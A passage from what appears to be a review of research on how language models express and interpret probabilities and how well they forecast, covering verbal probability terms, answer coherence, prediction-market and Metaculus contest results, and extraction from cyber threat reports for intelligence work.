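What a model has learned about a subject can also affect how it interprets someone else's probability words. In *Perceptions of Linguistic Uncertainty by Language Models and Humans*, Belem, Kelly and colleagues (2024) gave ten models sentences such as "Sonia believes it is unlikely that…" and asked how probable *Sonia* thought the event was. When the statements couldn't be checked, such as whether a stranger's boss has two pets, seven of the ten models matched the typical human answer more closely than the average person did.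 On trivia, the six best models rated the same expression 7 points lower on average when the statement was false than when it was true, a much larger difference than people showed. For "possible" the gap reached 49.5 points. These models are from 2024 or earlier, but the mistake would be serious in intelligence work. A tool summarizing a partner service's doubts could mix in its own estimate of the probability without any sign of this in the summary.

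### From number to word and back

Petridis and colleagues also tested whether models can convert a number to a word and back. They gave a model a number from 0 to 100 and asked for a word or short phrase that described it, then asked the same model in a separate query what number that phrase represents. Each model did this 150 times. A model that always answered 50 would be off by 25 points on average.

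| Model | Average round-trip error, in points |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 4.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.6 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 9.0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 15.0 |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 26.8 |
| Mistral 7B | 27.0 |
| Llama 3 8B | 27.7 |

The best of these results are about as accurate as the official vocabulary allows. If a writer follows Directive 203 perfectly, a reader always assumes the middle of the range, and all probabilities from 1% to 99% are equally common, the reader will be off by about 4.7 points on average, because seven terms have to cover the whole scale. GPT-5.5, which could choose its own phrases, did about as well. The bottom three models did worse than answering 50% every time would have, and the researchers could not distinguish Mistral 7B's results from chance. An agency that runs a small model on its own computers for security reasons should not assume that the results for large models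 apply to the small one.

Tang and colleagues tested a related step, choosing a probability word based on data. They showed GPT-4 twenty measured heights and asked it to choose a term for the chance that the next specimen would be below 99. In their example, 12 of the 20 heights are below 99, which suggests about 60%. GPT-4 did better than random choice on all four measures of consistency. But it scored nearly perfectly on one of them, which tests whether the term never weakens as the chance rises, because it chose the same term every time.

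### Changing the template but not the evidence

The wording of the question can matter as much as that of the answer. Chandrasekaran, Zaroukian and colleagues (2024) at the US Army Research Laboratory studied whether a model tracks changes in a source's reliability in *Developing a Framework to Evaluate Credibility Tracking in Large Language Models*. They gave it 30 days of forecasts by a fictional weatherman, each marked correct or incorrect. In some of the records, his accuracy fell sharply after day 15. The model then completed the sentence "On day 31, the weatherman said it would be", typically with something like "sunny. He was correct."

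The researchers ran each of six patterns of a weatherman's record 20 times and compared the share of "correct" continuations with the weatherman's accuracy over the last 15 days, rather than asking for a percentage. They scored the comparison from 0 (a perfect match) to 1 (the worst possible). Then they changed a word or two in the sentence.

| Sentence the model had to complete | Error score |
|---|---|
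| "the weatherman said", original run | 0.36 |
| "the weatherman said", repeated | 0.44 |
| "the weatherman likely said" | 0.28 |
| "the weatherman probably said" | 0.33 |
| "the weatherman most likely said" | 0.75 |

The researchers concluded that "likely" and "probably" help, perhaps because they make the model less reluctant to commit to an answer. The evidence for this is thin, because repeating the original sentence unchanged moved the score by 0.08, as much as "likely" improved it. "Most likely" worsened the score by far too much for this variation to explain. With those words in the sentence, the model always wrote that the weatherman was correct, which gives a score of exactly 0.75.

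Part of that is to be expected, because if a weatherman is right two days out of three, "correct" is the most likely result for day 31. But the model also wrote "correct" for a weatherman who had been wrong on each of the last 15 days.

The experiment used BLOOM, a 2022 model, and current models may well handle this task better. The experiment is still useful because it isolates the effect of wording. The weatherman's record followed the same patterns in every version, so adding "most" gave the model no information about him. If an analysis tool's answer about a ship changes when someone edits the template, at least part of the estimate comes from whoever wrote the template, and an analyst who checks only the retrieved documents will not find that part.

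Much newer models are also sensitive to the answer format. Jhang (2026), in *Hearsay or Fact?*, tested 15 model configurations, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5, on everyday scenes. Some prompts asked for a single probability, and others asked for five estimates with weights, which Jhang then averaged. Asking for five reduced the share of extreme answers (5% or less, or 95% or more) in every configuration, by 6.5 to 39 percentage points. A tool's designers could therefore make its assessments look more or less certain by choosing a different answer format.

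### Answers that contradict each other

A model can also give answers that cannot all be right. Suppose an analyst asks a tool four separate questions about a country's missile program and gets the following answers, which are made up for illustration.

| Question | Answer |
|---|---|
| Will the country test a missile by March 31? | 40% |
| Will March 31 pass without a test? | 50% |
| Will it test a missile by March 31 that flies over a neighbor? | 45% |
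| Will it test a missile by June 30? | 35% |

Each of the last three answers conflicts with the first. The chances of a test and of no test add up to only 90%, and a test over a neighbor gets a higher probability than a test of any kind. Any test by March 31 is also a test by June 30, so the later deadline must have at least as high a probability as the earlier one. A chatbot can easily break this last rule when someone presses it for the date of an attack and asks about one deadline after another.

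A bettor could make money from these answers. Suppose the tool sold tickets that pay $1 if an event happens, priced to match its stated probability, so that a ticket costs 40 cents when the tool says 40%. Someone who bought tickets for the first two answers would pay 90 cents and collect $1 whatever happened. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues, 2024) measures inconsistency by the profit that a bettor could guarantee against a forecaster's answers, using a more elaborate kind of market. This allows violations of ten different rules to be compared on one scale.

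The researchers asked models questions about real events, taking some questions from prediction sites and generating others from news articles. They asked each question separately. They counted answers as a violation if they were at least as inconsistent as giving 50% to an event and 60% to its opposite. These results are for o1-mini, one of the first reasoning models.

| Rule | Violations, prediction-site questions | Violations, news questions |
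|---|---|---|
| An event and its opposite add up to 100% | 58% | 52% |
| A reworded question gets the same answer | 56% | 53% |
| If one event implies another, it is no more likely | 27% | 18% |
| "A and B" fits with the answers for A and for B | 24% | 23% |

The third rule, which covers the deadlines, is easier to satisfy by luck because it only requires one number not to exceed another. Its lower figures therefore do not mean that models understand deadlines better than opposites.

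Some of the inconsistency follows a pattern. Zhu and Griffiths (2024), in *Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models*, asked four models about 24 pairs of events, such as rain and cold on a random day in England. They combined the answers in sums that equal zero if the probabilities are coherent. One such sum is the chance of rain, plus the chance of cold without rain, minus the chance of rain or cold. The models' sums differed from zero in much the same way as people's do, and the larger models' sums were closer to zero.

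Zhu and Griffiths suggest that the models, like people, shift every estimate toward 50%. If a forecaster gives its original estimate 80% of the weight and 50% the other 20%, a 10% chance of rain becomes 18%, a 20% chance of cold without rain becomes 26%, and a 30% chance of rain or cold becomes 34%. The first two should add up to the third, but they now total 44%, which is ten points higher. The researchers also sent each prompt five times with the same wording. The answers varied, most of all for events the models rated as neither very likely nor very unlikely.

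### Coherence in current models

All of those models are at least two years old. Potash (2026), in *Latent Coherence*, ran a related test on seven current ones in October, and some of its problems look a lot like intelligence analysis. In one, several sources disagree about whether a factory will close, and the model sees how often each source has been right before. It has to estimate the chance of closure, the chance that a particular newspaper is a careful source, and the chance of closure if the newspaper is careful and if it is careless. In separate queries, a coherent model might answer as follows:

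- the newspaper is careful: 25.8%
- the factory will close, if the newspaper is careful: 11.4%
- the factory will close, if the newspaper is careless: 37.4%

The overall chance of closure must then be 0.258 × 11.4% + 0.742 × 37.4%, or 30.7%. Potash compared each model's direct answer with the figure its other answers implied. He measured the gap in log-odds, a scale on which 0.1 is about 2.5 percentage points when the probability is near 50%. He also asked some questions in three wordings, to separate gaps that change with the phrasing from gaps that persist.

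| Model | Average gap (log-odds) | Gap that persists across wordings |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.08 | 0.08 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.12 | none detected |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 0.15 | 0.27 |
| Grok 4.7 | 0.21 | none detected |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.26 | 0.28 |
| GLM 5.3 | 0.26 | none detected |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 0.37 | 0.35 |

(The columns use different kinds of average, so they cannot be compared with each other.)

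The top two models were off by less than 2 percentage points on average. Models now almost always pass simple checks, such as whether the probabilities of all the possibilities add up to 100%. In earlier tests, o1-mini failed such checks in more than half of cases, although those tests asked for open forecasts about the world, while Potash's questions supply the relevant records.

GLM 5.3 and Gemini 3.8 Flash have the same average gap, but the last column shows that GLM's mostly scatters around zero as the wording changes, so asking in several wordings and averaging the answers would reduce it. Gemini's inconsistencies persist when the wording changes, and because they also differ from question to question, no fixed correction would remove them.

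Every model did almost perfectly on the simpler problems when the prompt gave all the numbers. The large gaps appeared when the evidence was verbal ("most sources are careful") and the claim combined several parts. On those problems the average gap reached 0.64 for Gemini 3.8 Flash (roughly the difference between 50% and 65%) and 0.80 for Claude Haiku 5.5 (roughly the difference between 50% and 69%). Intelligence reports usually resemble these harder problems. Longer reasoning did not make the answers more coherent. The two most coherent models wrote 400 to 500 tokens of reasoning per answer, while DeepSeek wrote about 16,900. When models reasoned longer about one wording of a question than another, their answers were no more coherent.

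### Responding to new evidence

*Do Language Models Update their Forecasts with New Information?* (2025) introduced EvolveCast, which tests whether models revise their forecasts on real questions when the evidence changes. For 1,613 pairs of a question and a news item, models gave a probability before and after seeing the item. The reference was the change in the community forecast on the forecasting site Metaculus over the same period. The researchers concluded that models treat news as background text and don't shift their probabilities enough in response. Even showing the models the human forecast brought no measurable improvement. Jhang points out a weakness in this conclusion: the study's main text scores errors and direction but does not directly compare the size of the models' revisions with that of the human ones. A retrieved news item may also contain several developments that point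 in different directions.

Jhang's own experiment avoids the second problem by adding one sentence that human annotators had already marked as strengthening or weakening a claim. In all 15 configurations, the estimates moved in the right direction on average, by 16 to 29 points. When the sentence began with "Someone said that" instead of "Here is something else you learned", the shift was 2 to 9 points smaller in 13 of the 15.

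This seems sensible, since hearsay should count for less than fact. But in many configurations the hearsay wording also made the probability more likely to move in the wrong direction, which a reasonable discount for hearsay wouldn't do. Nobody knows how far the probabilities should have moved in these scenes, so the experiment can't show whether models react too much or too little.

### Whether inconsistent answers are wrong

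Within each of the seven models that Potash tested, questions with a larger gap between the direct answer and the figure pieced together from other answers also had larger errors. Answers with a large gap were on average two to five times as far from the truth as answers with almost none. Some of this is unavoidable, because two estimates that are far apart cannot both be close to the right figure. An analyst can calculate the gap without knowing the right figure, so it is a useful warning, but it does not show which estimate to drop. The direct answer was usually the worse one for Gemini 3.8 Flash, while the pieced-together figure was usually worse for Claude Haiku 5.5.

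Paleka and colleagues likewise found that more consistent forecasters tended to have better Brier scores, especially when they were consistent about conditional probabilities. The link was weak for other rules, and on the news questions, forecasters that followed the rule about opposites more closely tended to have worse scores. Adjusting a model's answers to obey a rule did not reliably improve its forecasts.

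In the missile test example, the tool gave contradictory probabilities of 40% for a test by March 31 and 50% for no test. Replacing these with 45% and 55% lowers the combined squared error from 0.61 to 0.605 if the test happens, and from 0.41 to 0.405 if it doesn't. Zhu and Griffiths note a mathematical proof that every incoherent set of answers can be improved in this way. The analyst can therefore be certain only that the original pair was flawed and that the number in the report would have depended on whether the question was about "a test" or "no test".

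But the improvement is tiny. If the true chance was 45%, both original answers were within five points of the truth. A tool that answered 90% and 10% would have been coherent but 45 points off. Analysts need to compare a tool's forecasts with what happened to find out how accurate it is.

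## Forecasts scored against what happened

The easiest forecasts to score are those on questions from prediction markets, where people bet on events and the price serves as the crowd's probability estimate. The exchange has to announce an outcome to settle the bets, so researchers can give models hundreds of these questions and compute Brier scores within weeks.

### KalshiBench

*Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?* (Nel, 2025) tested five leading models of late 2025 on 300 questions from Kalshi, a regulated US exchange. The questions covered sports, politics, entertainment, company news and other subjects, and closed in October and November 2025, after what Nel took to be the models' training cutoff. The models received only each question and its settlement rules. Nel instructed them to be calibrated and asked for a yes or no answer, followed by the probability of "yes"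 as a number from 0 to 100.

Forty percent of the events happened, so a forecaster who said 40% every time would have scored about 0.24.

| Forecaster | Correct answers | Calibration error | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 69.3% | 0.120 | 0.227 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 64.3% | 0.284 | 0.339 |
| Qwen3-235B | 65.7% | 0.297 | 0.346 |
| Kimi-K2 | 67.1% | 0.298 | 0.347 |
| GPT-5.2-XHigh | 65.3% | 0.395 | 0.433 |
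| Always 40% | 60% | about 0 | 0.24 |

On these figures, only Claude beat the base rate, and by a small margin. Nel also concluded that long reasoning harms calibration, because GPT-5.2 reasoned the longest and had the largest calibration error.

Much of the poor scoring probably comes from how the study collected the numbers. Each number was supposed to be the probability of "yes", so a model that was 90% sure of "no" should have written 10. But GPT-5.2 answered "no" 231 times and gave a number below 50 only once. It almost certainly wrote 90 to mean that it was 90% sure of "no", and the scoring treated this as a 90% chance of "yes". The other models made the same mistake to varying degrees, though Claude hardly made it at all.

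| Model | "No" answers | Numbers below 50 | Average confidence minus accuracy | Wrong when over 90% confident |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 191 | 177 | 4.5 points | 20.8% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 204 | 42 | 9.4 points | 14.7% |
| Kimi-K2 | 211 | 70 | 12.3 points | 31.1% |
| GPT-5.2-XHigh | 231 | 1 | 14.8 points | 27.7% |
| Qwen3-235B | 228 | 117 | 16.0 points | 32.4% |

The last two columns treat the number as the model's confidence in whichever answer it gave, so the mix-up doesn't affect them. On this reading, GPT-5.2's forecasts have a Brier score of roughly 0.25, close to the base rate's 0.24 and far better than the published 0.433. GPT-5.2 is also no longer an outlier, which removes most of the evidence that long reasoning harms calibration.

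The models were still overconfident. When they were more than 90% confident, fewer than 10% of their answers should have been wrong, but 15% to 32% were. High confidence also added little information. Claude's error rate was 27% when it was more than 70% confident and 21% when it was more than 90% confident. An officer who asked one of these models a question of this kind, without giving it any news to read, should have treated "95%" as closer to 75%.

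### A larger test on Polymarket questions

In *Can LLMs Predict the Future?*, Li, Li and Cong (2026) ran a similar test on 3,000 questions from Polymarket, another prediction market. The six models again worked from the question alone, without search. On the roughly 1,500 questions settled after June 2025, always forecasting the base rate would have scored about 0.216.

| Model | Brier score | Improvement on the base rate |
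|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0.183 | 0.033 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.186 | 0.030 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.189 | 0.028 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.192 | 0.024 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 0.210 | 0.006 (not significant) |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.234 | −0.018 |

All four Claude models clearly beat the base rate on five times as many questions as KalshiBench used, but their error was only 11% to 15% lower. The study has no human forecasts or market prices for comparison, so it cannot show how much better a good forecaster would have done.

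Newer versions were no better than older ones, and Opus 4.6 was slightly but significantly worse than Opus 4.1. The subject of the question made a larger difference. On 34 geopolitical questions, Opus 4.1 scored 0.102, its best result in any category of reasonable size, while Opus 4.6 scored 0.229, its worst. Thirty-four questions are too few to establish that Opus 4.6 is bad at geopolitics, but the reversal is a reason not to assume that a new version will forecast as well as the old one. The Department of War plans to field models within 30 days of release, which leaves little time to collect and score forecasts from each one.

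### The Iran war as it unfolded

*When AI Navigates the Fog of War* (Li, Li and Zhou, 2026) came much closer to an intelligence analyst's daily work. The researchers chose 11 moments in the first days of the war between Iran, the United States and Israel, from February 27 to March 6, 2026. For each moment, they gave five models the news published up to then and asked several questions, 42 in all. The questions included whether the United States would strike Iranian territory, whether Iran would try to disrupt shipping through the Strait of Hormuz, and whether NATO would become involved. The fighting began after the models' training data ended.

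The researchers scored each answer as 1 minus the gap between the probability and the outcome, so a model that always answered 50% would score 0.50. The models averaged 0.72.

| Subject | Average score |
|---|---|
| Economic effects | 0.79 |
| Outbreak of the war | 0.74 |
| Escalation to other countries | 0.67 |
| Political signals and leadership | 0.67 |

These scores are hard to compare with Brier scores because forecasters can score higher by exaggerating. If an event has a 70% chance, a forecaster who says 70% earns 0.58 on average, while one who says 100% earns 0.70. Li and colleagues acknowledge that a habit of answering 95% or 100% can raise a model's score, and they treat the numbers as secondary to the models' reasoning. Many questions also had no deadline, so the researchers gave each at least a week and counted anything that hadn't happened by the time of writing as a "no".

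Still, the ranking of subjects makes sense. Once tankers are burning, higher oil prices have causes that any news reader can trace, whereas a government's next decision depends on intentions it may be hiding. The models did worst after nine countries had become involved and Israel had invaded Lebanon. They averaged 0.55 on whether the war would widen further, whether several countries would start ground operations and whether Iran would increase its support for Hezbollah. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 0.35 and Gemini 3.1 Flash 0.42, both worse than they would have scored by answering 50% every time.

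The day before the first strikes, news reports described both a huge American military buildup and progress at talks in Geneva. GPT-5.4 and Gemini gave considerable weight to the talks and treated the buildup mainly as leverage. Claude's forecast gave diplomacy a much lower probability, on the grounds that a deployment of that size had created its own momentum. That forecast was better, but Claude scored low a few days later, so one good forecast is weak evidence of forecasting skill.

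### When the model already knows the outcome

All three studies tried to use events that could not have appeared in the models' training data. If a model was trained on text up to August, that text probably included the result of an election held in June, so the model's "forecast" of that election may just repeat the result. Researchers call this leakage, and it makes a model look like a better forecaster than it is. Telling the model to ignore what it knows does not reliably fix this. The Iran war study cites experiments in which models told to act as if they lacked certain knowledge behaved differently from models that actually lacked it.

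Leakage can easily happen by accident. The Polymarket study by Li and colleagues used June 30, 2025 as the dividing line between old and new questions for every model, but it lists Sonnet 4.6's training cutoff as January 2026. Sonnet 4.6's training data could therefore have included the outcomes of some new questions. Still, it did no better than Sonnet 4.5, and none of the Claude models scored better on questions settled before 2025 than on later ones. Leakage therefore seems to have had little effect on the study's averages. A model may well not recall the outcome of a minor bet even if it was in the training data.

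A search tool meant to retrieve only pages from before an event may still reveal the outcome by returning an article with a wrong date or one that its publisher later updated. The problem is worse for famous cases. An agency that tested a model on the 2002 Iraq estimate would learn almost nothing about the model's forecasting ability, because the model has very likely read that the weapons described in the estimate did not exist.

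The surest protection is to collect forecasts before anyone knows the answer, as live contests do. These contests take longer, and nobody can rerun them later under the same conditions, but models have also done best in them.

### The Metaculus contests

Metaculus's recurring forecasting contest, the Metaculus Cup, is open to people and bots. De Neufville (2026), who works with the AI forecasting company Preseen, reports in *Tetlock Among the Machines* that a Preseen system came third in the spring 2026 Cup. A year earlier, he had written that the best language models still couldn't compete with the best human forecasters on social and political questions, but he has since changed his mind. On August 20, shortly before the summer Cup ended, a bot was in first place, two people were next, and AI systems held five of the top ten places. *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future* (AFP,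 2026) reports that AI systems held first and second place when the contest closed in September, the first time an AI had won.

Points in the Cup accumulate across questions, which favors forecasters who answer every question from the day it opens. Bots can do this easily, but few people have the time. Metaculus also runs a more controlled comparison, in which a team of ten professional forecasters and a team of the ten best bots answer the same questions. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports the latest round, on questions from May to August 2026, and the earlier ones.

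| Round | Bot team's average score against the professionals |
|---|---|
| July–September 2024 | −11.3 |
| October–December 2024 | −8.9 |
| January–March 2025 | −17.7 |
| April–June 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

A score of zero would mean the two teams did equally well. Metaculus bases its scores on the logarithm of the probability each team gave to what happened, multiplied by 100. On a yes-or-no question, 20 points is about the difference between giving the actual outcome 70% and giving it 57%, while 0.26 points is the difference between 70% and 69.8%.

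The professionals' lead in the summer was so small compared with the variation between questions that two equally good teams would produce a gap at least that large about 93% of the time. The professionals' earlier advantage has almost disappeared, though this doesn't prove that the teams were equally good.

In the individual ranking, four of the ten professionals beat every bot, and professionals took six of the top ten places, down from nine in the spring. The average bot was much weaker than the ten on the team. Wilson's combined team of all 274 bots trailed the professionals by 12 points. According to *FutureEval Spring Results*, the professionals' opponents in the spring round were the bots that finished in the top ten, but an agency has to choose its tool before it knows which ones will do well.

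### ForecastBench

The other main benchmark is ForecastBench, run by the Forecasting Research Institute. Epoch AI explains that it uses only questions about events whose outcomes nobody knows yet, so models cannot have read the answers in training. Market questions, taken from prediction markets and forecasting sites, count for half of its comparison with people. The other half comes from dataset questions, which a program generates from statistics such as share prices, economic indicators and ACLED's records of armed conflict. Models are compared with the median forecast of superforecasters, people with outstanding records in earlier tournaments.

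Ordinary models trailed the superforecasters through 2025. In October of that year, GPT-4.5 had a Brier score of 0.101, compared with 0.081 for the superforecasters, according to *AI forecasting in 2026*. A month later, *AIA Forecaster* (2025) reported that a purpose-built system had matched them on ForecastBench questions. By July 2026, several systems had probably matched the superforecasters on the public leaderboard, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. These included entries from xAI and Google DeepMind, and a system from the company Cassi AI ranked highest. Cassi's system was the first AI system to rank above the superforecasters on market questions. In preliminary results, 17 entries ranked above them on dataset questions.

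The comparison with people is indirect. The Forecasting Research Institute last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024, and it noted in an earlier post, *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters*, that the superforecasters and the newest models had answered no questions in common. The Institute therefore adjusts the scores for its estimate of how hard each question was, a method it says grows less reliable over time. It planned a new round with superforecasters for the fall of 2026.

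A more serious objection is that ForecastBench shows forecasters the current market price on its market questions, so a model can score well on them by copying that price. Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' predictions and so has a stake in the matter, points out in *Not So Fast* that GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices it was shown.

In *The Copier Line*, Dominus (2026) checked whether forecasters improved on the market prices they were given. ForecastBench had tested 527 forecasters by August 11. Among those with enough settled market questions, 442 did worse than the market price, and none beat it by more than luck could explain across so many tests. Cassi's system and the superforecasters came closest. Their parity on these questions may therefore be partly due to both staying close to a good market price.

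This objection doesn't apply to the dataset questions, which have no market price to copy. The systems' lead on these questions appears to be real, though the Institute notes that language models are especially well suited to looking up figures and working out base rates.

### What contest systems add to a single answer

In KalshiBench, models gave one answer with no access to news. The top contest systems do much more before they produce a probability. Cassi's system breaks the question into smaller ones, writes search queries, retrieves recent articles and discards those that are irrelevant or outdated. Several models then make forecasts, and another model examines their reasoning and produces the final probability. Torchcast, whose entries led the preliminary ranking on ForecastBench, combines commercial models with ones it has trained itself. Builders also compare their systems' past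 forecasts with the outcomes and correct for the errors they find.

In the spring 2026 Cup, a bot that paired Claude Sonnet 4.5 with a news search service came 33rd of 1,130 entrants, according to *AI forecasting in 2026*, but many of those entrants answered only a few questions. Among the 54 who had answered most of the questions, the bot was also 33rd. Preseen's purpose-built system did better, coming third in the same contest.

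It's less clear which parts of these systems matter most. *What AI forecasting strategy works best* compared 33 features of about 42 bots with the bots' scores. Using GPT-5.4 for the final forecast had the strongest link with success, followed by checking similar questions and markets. But none of the links was statistically significant after a correction for the chance links expected with so many features and so few bots. Averaging many forecasts doesn't guarantee success either, since the team of all 274 bots did much worse than the team of ten.

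General-purpose models are catching up with the specialized systems. In *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, Alexander (2026) estimates that they are only about six months behind. Even so, an officer who types a question into a chatbot on GenAI.mil should not expect it to match a contest winner's record unless it runs the same searches and checks and someone has scored its forecasts.

### How human analysts compare

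Poor scores for a model matter less if the analysts it assists are no better. Analysts have a mixed reputation. In *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?*, Harford (2026) recounts how the psychologist Philip Tetlock noticed in the 1980s that respected geopolitical experts disagreed fundamentally about how the cold war was going. They couldn't all have been right, which raised the question of what their expertise was worth.

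*Accuracy of Forecasts in Strategic Intelligence* (Mandel and Barnes, 2014), the best-known scoring of forecasts from inside an intelligence service, compared 1,514 forecasts from Canadian intelligence reports with what happened. The analysts, especially the senior ones, were good at telling events that would happen from those that would not, and their probabilities were fairly well calibrated. Their main error was expressing more doubt than their record justified, especially on hard questions and on those that mattered most for policy.

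The models in KalshiBench erred in the opposite direction, toward overconfidence. An overconfident model may lead a commander to order a boarding on weak evidence, while an underconfident analyst may delay a justified one.

But these results don't show that analysts forecast better than models. The Canadian forecasts came from the analysts' own reports and included many easy ones, and the analysts had information that no model in these studies has seen. Later research mostly moved from working analysts to forecasting tournaments, including those sponsored by the US intelligence community in which Tetlock's team identified the superforecasters. Alexander points out in *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* that a forecasting score means little unless readers can compare it with the score of a group whose ability they understand, such as CIA analysts. Neither ForecastBench nor the Metaculus comparison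 includes a team of CIA analysts.

### How far contest results carry over

Typical questions in the spring Metaculus round were how many vehicles Tesla would deliver in the first quarter and whether OpenAI would file to go public before March 15. Each has precise wording, a deadline at most a few months away, and a public answer, and thousands of articles discuss the companies involved. A system with a good record on such questions can give grounded estimates on similar ones, including some military ones. An analyst's question about whether recorded clashes in a province will increase next month, for example, is similar to those ForecastBench scores with ACLED's data.

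Whether a ship carries missile parts is a very different question. It concerns an existing fact that someone is hiding. No prediction market covers the cargo, so a system that usually starts from a market price loses one of its best inputs. The search step may have three relevant reports in the files to find instead of a thousand articles on the web. If nobody boards the ship, the system's builders have no outcome to correct it against.

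Contest scores also reveal little about how well a tool forecasts rare events. Suppose one ship in a thousand carries nuclear material. One tool gives every ship the correct probability of 0.1%, and another gives every ship 1%. Their average Brier scores differ by (0.01 − 0.001)², or about 0.00008, which is far too little to notice in a contest with a few hundred questions. But the second tool would lead a navy to expect ten such ships in every thousand instead of one. A system could therefore win the Metaculus Cup even if its probabilities for the rare events that most worry governments were wrong by a factor of ten.

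Opponents also try to deceive. A smuggler may forge a cargo list, and a government may keep negotiating while it prepares to attack, whereas Tesla doesn't plant false reports to mislead people who forecast its deliveries. Methods that do well in contests can therefore fail against opponents. Averaging twenty forecasts from one system cancels out random differences, for example, but all twenty may rest on the same forged list. Asking several models helps less than it might seem to, because they tend to be wrong together. In the Polymarket study, the correlation between different models' errors averaged 0.62 on the later questions and was highest among the Claude models.

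Commanders often want to know what will follow from their own choices, such as whether a rival will retaliate if the navy boards the ship. Alexander says nobody yet knows how far the contest success extends to some kinds of question, including these conditional forecasts. They are also hard to score. If the navy boards the ship, analysts can check the forecast of what happens after a boarding, but they can never check the forecast for leaving the ship alone.

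## Tests on reports and source documents

Much of an analyst's daily work is saying what a body of reporting shows and how strongly. Researchers can test a model on this sooner than on forecasts, because they can check its answers against the documents instead of waiting for an event. Most of these tests count false or unsupported statements but don't measure calibration. Two studies of reports on cyberattacks measured both.

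### Extracting facts from cyber threat reports

After a cyberattack, security companies often publish a report on the hacking group, the software flaws it exploited and the way it got in. Mezzi, Massacci and Tuma (2025), in *Large Language Models Are Unreliable for Cyber Threat Intelligence*, had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Mistral Large 2 extract these details from 350 such reports. Several earlier studies had found that 83% to 89% of the items their models extracted were correct, but their inputs were 18 to 106 words long. The 350 reports averaged 3,009 words.

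| Item | Share of extracted items that were correct | Share of correct items that the models found |
|---|---|---|
| Hacking group | 87–89% | 87–89% |
| Campaign (group and start date) | 72–77% | 72–77% |
| Software flaws exploited | 67–72% | 87–90% |
| Method of attack | 53–68% | 74–83% |

(The ranges cover the three models.)

The models found most of the flaws but also listed many that didn't belong. A long report on one attack usually mentions others for comparison, and the models often confused the attacks with one another.

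Worked examples and fine-tuning (further training on reports with known answers) had mixed effects in Mezzi and colleagues' tests, although the researchers conclude that both help little. On a combined score for the two columns, which runs from 0 to 1, examples raised all three models' results for extracting software flaws from 0.76–0.80 to 0.81–0.85 but lowered the scores for group names. Fine-tuning raised Gemini's score for attack methods from 0.71 to 0.87 but cut GPT-4o's score for campaigns from 0.72 to 0.58. An agency that adjusts a model for one kind of item therefore has to retest it on the others.

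The researchers also gave each model the same input ten times, with the randomness set as low as possible. They call the models inconsistent, but the average scores for extraction varied by no more than about 3 points. The variation reached 6 points when the models answered from memory, given only a group's name and a short description. These averages can't show how often an analyst who asks twice gets two different answers, because a model could miss a flaw in one report on the first run and a flaw in another report on the second and still have the same average.

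Mezzi and colleagues measured confidence using token probabilities, which they could obtain only for GPT-4o. They multiplied the probabilities of the tokens in each item and compared the result with how often such items were correct. They did not ask any model to state a percentage.

| Item | Calibration error, no examples | With examples | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hacking group | 0.16 | 0.17 | 0.25 |
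| Campaign | 0.25 | 0.26 | 0.48 |
| Software flaws | 0.28 | 0.35 | 0.18 |
| Method of attack | 0.13 | 0.19 | 0.27 |

Giving examples worsened the match between confidence and accuracy for every item, and fine-tuning improved it only for software flaws. The figures for attack methods need some caution because two of them are hard to reconcile. Without examples, GPT-4o had a calibration error of only 0.13 but a Brier score of 0.46, far worse than the 0.25 it would have received by always answering 50%.

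### What a stated 90% refers to

In October 2026, Qian tested newer models on the same collection and this time asked them to rate their confidence in each item from 0 to 100 (*From Unreliable to Usable*). Two low-cost models, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and GLM-5.3-Flash, gave average ratings of 80 to over 90, but only 5% to 32% of their items were correct. GPT-6.1 Sol, a stronger model, was also poorly calibrated, with a calibration error of 0.63 to 0.94 depending on the kind of item.

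Part of this gap comes from strict marking. The answer key lists only the main flaws in each attack, at most two per report, while GLM-5.3-Flash extracted about 15. Qian had other language models classify a sample of 360 extracted items, and estimated from the results that about 66% of the items marked wrong were background mentions, such as a flaw from an earlier attack. Another 20% were relevant to the attack but missing from the answer key, and only 1.2% had no support in the report.

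So hallucination accounts for very little of the error. A rating of 90 would be reasonable, or even a bit low, as the probability that the report mentions the flaw, but it is badly wrong as the probability that the hackers used the flaw in this attack, which is what someone deciding what to repair first needs to know. A probability must refer to a definite claim before anyone can call it right or wrong. The same ambiguity could arise with the ship, where a tool's 70% might be the probability that the reports discuss missile parts or that the parts are in the hold.

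Qian also ran each extraction five times and used the share of runs that produced an item as its confidence. For software flaws, this reduced the two low-cost models' calibration error to 0.16–0.21, compared with 0.84–0.94 for their stated ratings. It also helped in deciding what to check first. Overall, 32% of DeepSeek's group names were correct, but among the 30% that recurred most often, half were correct.

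In 45 test cases, Qian inserted one sentence with a false attribution into the report, which reversed 96% to 100% of the models' high-confidence judgments. This is partly excusable because the models' task was to say what the report claims, so their confidence doesn't indicate whether a source is truthful. Less excusably, when the inserted sentence mentioned a made-up flaw and explicitly marked it as unrelated, the models still connected it to the attack in up to 27% of cases.

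### When an opinion becomes a fact

Reporters also search large collections of documents and have to say who claimed what. In *Not Wrong, But Untrue*, Hagar, Agustianto and Diakopoulos (2025) tested ChatGPT, Gemini and Google's NotebookLM on this task, using 300 news articles, legal documents and academic papers about the attempt to ban TikTok in the United States. They asked the tools five questions, from very broad to very specific, about sets of 10, 100 or 300 documents. One researcher then checked the answers sentence by sentence.

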